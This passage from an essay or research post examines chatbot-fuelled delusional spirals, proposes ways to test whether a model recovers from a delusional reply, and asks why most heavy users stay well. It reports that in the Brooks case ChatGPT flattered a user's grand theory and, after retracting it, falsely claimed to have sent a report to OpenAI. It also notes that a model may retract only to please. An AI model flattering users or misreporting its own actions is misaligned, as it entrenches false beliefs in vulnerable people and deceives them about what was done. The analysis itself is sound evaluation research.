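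To test recovery, a researcher could insert a delusional reply into a conversation and examine what the model writes next. DelusionEval comes close to this, but it measures only whether the bad behavior continues, not whether the model tells the user that the earlier reply was wrong. A model that changed the subject would pass such a test and leave the user believing the claim.

Brooks's conversation suggests further requirements for a test. ChatGPT eventually retracted its claims, but then falsely claimed to have sent a report to OpenAI. A simple test would still count the retraction as a success, while a stricter one would check whether the retraction is true. It would also have the simulated user object and change sides, since a chatbot that withdraws a claim only to please the user may bring it back for the same reason. And it would include sound replies that the user wrongly disputes,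 because a chatbot that retracts everything under pressure hasn't shown that it can correct its errors.

Recovery may conflict with efforts to make models more self-consistent. Mehta and colleagues call self-consistency a double-edged sword because a consistent model also sticks to its errors. They can't tell from their data how much recovery would help users, because their model doesn't cover corrections.

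### Heavy users who do not spiral

If long use without outside correction were enough to cause harm, we would expect many more people to be harmed. Augustin and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users, or more than half a million people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. According to the Pulitzer Center, OpenAI has since cautioned that its estimates are uncertain and may change significantly. Adler, in a post quoted by Santa Clara University, pointed out that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that make them look good. The estimate also includes people who would have been ill without a chatbot, and it doesn't show how many of them were heavy users.

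Brooks used ChatGPT for two years before his spiral. His lawyers attribute the change to the product, because in April 2025 OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory and released the flattering GPT-4o update. But what he discussed with ChatGPT had changed too. Someone who cooks from a bad recipe finds out when they eat the food, whereas a theory of emerging numbers may never be tested against anything that could contradict it.

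Much heavy use probably comes with built-in correction. Someone who writes software with a chatbot all day sees programs crash and colleagues reject changes. Brooks also wrote code, but he relied on ChatGPT to tell him what the results meant. The fifth premise predicts that heavy users who stay well get more correction from sources the chatbot doesn't interpret for them, or take that correction more seriously. They may also differ in other ways. Some never bring up a grand idea, and others may sleep well and have no tendency toward psychosis.

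No study has compared users who spiraled with users who didn't on this point. Yang and colleagues interviewed people who had already spiraled, and the 19 donated chat histories come from people who reported harm. A useful study would match heavy users who spiraled with equally heavy users who discussed equally odd ideas and didn't, then count how often each person met an objection, who raised it, and whether the person asked the chatbot about it before deciding what to think.
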